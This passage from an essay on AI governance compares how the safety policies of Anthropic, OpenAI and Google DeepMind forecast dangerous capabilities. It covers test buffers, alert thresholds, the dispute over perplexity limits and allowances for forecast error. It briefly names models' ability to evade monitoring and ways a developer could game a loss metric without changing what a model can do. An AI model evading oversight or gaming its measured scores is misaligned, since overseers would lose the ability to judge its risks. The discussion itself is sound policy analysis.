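Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, required the company to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. It also required a buffer, so that a model that passed the tests would still be below the danger level if Anthropic trained it with six times as much effective compute.

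Using such a buffer requires predicting what score a sixfold increase would produce, which is where forecasts from smaller runs are weakest. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Some of its tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought this made little difference, but Davidson and colleagues had estimated that step-by-step reasoning helps as much as increasing compute more than ninefold, so leaving it out could have used up the whole buffer.

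By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had replaced the buffer with a judgement about how much further training and elicitation would raise scores before the next round of tests. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits it to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

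The main text of the current policy has neither a compute trigger nor a buffer. Its reporting duties begin once a model exists. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising this to publish an analysis.

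One threshold in the policy does depend on a forecast. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes "or expects" twice the normal rate of progress, and if automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American regulators that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document from the day before, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both can be true, since the statement to regulators was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. This is a rare case of a company applying a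 safety threshold because of a forecast. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic extended well above and below the threshold, so the company could have defended either conclusion.

OpenAI's commitments have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among the purposes of its first Preparedness Framework and planned tests at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the doubling rule and applies to any new deployment that could plausibly reach a new danger level. It allows for later improvements by treating a test result as a lower bound on what people will eventually get from the model. This is the right reading, but it leaves open how far above the bound to plan. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance is required. In May 2026, to fit the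 European Code and a Californian law, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

That August, after a few days of evaluating Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. To its credit, it announced this the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI relied mostly on tests, so it reached this conclusion after it already had the model, and anyone who needed to prepare had only the time between the announcement and the release.

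Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a working buffer. Its first version, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The version of September 2025 relies on an alert threshold, a score low enough to flag a model before it could become dangerous by the next round of tests. The right threshold depends on how fast models improve. If an ability doubles every d months and the tests are t months apart, then

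alert level = danger level × 2^(−t/d)

If a company tests its models' time horizons every six months and those horizons double every 6.5 months, the alert threshold should be about half the dangerous level. With METR's latest estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time, the threshold should be about a third of the dangerous level, and a company that kept the old threshold would get its warning too late. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up, but it gives no formula for doing so.

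None of the three companies promises to publish, before training a model, a forecast of its capabilities that includes a range. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

### The dispute over perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, propose evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They say developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They point to perplexity as the measure, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

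People forecast particular abilities badly, which is a good argument for limiting perplexity instead. To limit an ability, somebody has to name it and build a test for it. Pachocki can't name the abilities he expects at a log-perplexity of about 0.7, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity would apply even if nobody had named or tested for those abilities. The condition for crossing it could be having a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written-out reasoning.

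Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. According to Mowshowitz, a METR employee, speaking personally, gave this as a reason to prefer perplexity. Developers can also predict perplexity before training, which nobody can do reliably for a score on a capability test. The best published scaling laws are off by about 1% when predicting a larger model's loss, or 0.007 for a loss of 0.7. If OpenAI can do as well, it could tell before training whether a run was likely to cross a given limit.

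Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The first, as his figures for GPT-4o and o3 showed, is that loss can't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's own figures support him. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a loss of 0.87, just below that of GPT-4.5, the limit would have had no effect on the rise of reasoning models, including o1, o3 and GPT-5.2.

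Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the number without changing what the model can do, by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Even honest comparisons are difficult. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the losses per token are

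1,170 / 1,300 = 0.90 and 1,170 / 1,800 = 0.65

The second model would appear to have passed the level at which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, although it is no better than the first. Researchers can fix this by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, as Ivanov did in the study of open models. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

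Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Nobody has tested this, but Ivanov's results for open models suggest that a cap would have slowed progress to about half its speed (95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a cap could achieve, and is especially unsure whether it would hold once companies had no other way to improve their models.

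Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators based inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. The two sides are closer than they look, because Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan is right that loss alone would be a poor limit, but practice material and test software can change a capability score as easily as formatting can change a loss. The evidence supports using loss to forecast pretraining and something else to forecast everything after it.

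### Allowances that authors recommend

Authors who have studied forecast errors, or have made forecasts themselves, recommend several additions to a forecast made before training. Each has a cost.

One approach is to widen the forecast's range according to past errors. Shlyakhter proposed this for physics, energy and population, and the Code's reference to the accuracy of similar assessments suggests the same approach. The arithmetic is easy, but the wider range may not help much in making a decision. A developer also needs a record of its own past forecasts, and hardly any company has published one.

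Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain gives forecasters a separate term for post-training. Adding it takes an afternoon and prevents the worst mistake, assuming that later techniques add nothing. But the published estimates of these gains are rough, and the method fails for a jump as large as o3's on ARC-AGI-1.

The Code and the companies' early policies call for tests at intermediate stages of development. These take staff time and computing, and they can be done badly if they come too often. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six partly to avoid rushed elicitation. A model halfway through pretraining has also had no reinforcement learning, so testing it reveals little about the finished product. Evaluators would have to give it some post-training first, which adds to the time and computing each test takes.

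In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models and hoped this would become a common goal in the field, but it hasn't. One reason is probably that competitors could learn from a forecast what a company is building. Pachocki mentions the same concern about publishing OpenAI's loss figures, though he decided that safety mattered more. A company could avoid most of this risk by giving the forecast to an outside body and publishing it after the model's release.

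Several authors want people outside the project to look for errors and omitted causes. Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that American law require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. This access risks exposing company secrets, and few people are available to do the work. Anthropic says in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its risk reports. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for it. The reviewers get about 30 days and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.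 Reviewers who see only a finished report can find a bad argument, but they are less likely to notice an omitted cause. Embedded evaluators are more likely to notice one, provided they see the plan before training starts.

The last allowance is a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", and a version of METR's template calls for "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". With a margin, developers will sometimes restrict or delay a model that would have been harmless. A margin also has to protect against whatever the forecaster left out, as Hanford's spare fuel channels did. A margin on a biology test score doesn't protect against a surprise in cybersecurity, but stronger security for the model's weights helps in either case.

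### Can a wide range justify anything?

A reasonable objection to making all these allowances is that the forecast's range may become too wide to influence the decision about whether to train the model. If a model could score anywhere from 25% to 100% on a test of some dangerous skill, a developer who wants to train it can point to the low end, and a regulator who wants to stop the training can point to the high end.

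This happens when nobody has said beforehand which part of the range to act on. OpenAI's rule for Astra required it to assume the dangerous level if it could not rule that level out, so uncertainty led to more caution. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same evidence would have led to less caution. Either rule makes a wide range usable, but if a company picks its rule after seeing the forecast, the objection applies however wide or narrow the range is.

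Forecasters can also pay a price for width. Statisticians use an interval score, in which lower is better. For a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, it is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result missed it

Suppose the model scores 74. A forecast of 60 to 70 gets 50, which is its width of 10 plus 10 times its miss of 4. A forecast of 50 to 80 gets 30, and one of 25 to 100 gets 75. Lower is better, so the widest range does worst, even though it was certain to contain the result. Over many forecasts, forecasters score best by giving the range they honestly believe. This only works if companies record their forecasts, and a company that trains two or three large models a year will need a long time to build a record.

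For a yes-or-no danger, a probability can be enough to make a decision, without a range. If a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that harm is above 2%. In the earlier example of a possibly flawed argument, allowing for a flaw raised the forecast from 1% to 3.8%, which justifies buying the safeguard. If the chance of crossing the danger threshold when the argument is wrong were 5% instead of 15%, the forecast would be 1.8%, just under the level that justifies it. The decision depends on a guess, but the developer has to write that guess down, so a regulator who thinks 5% is too low can dispute it.
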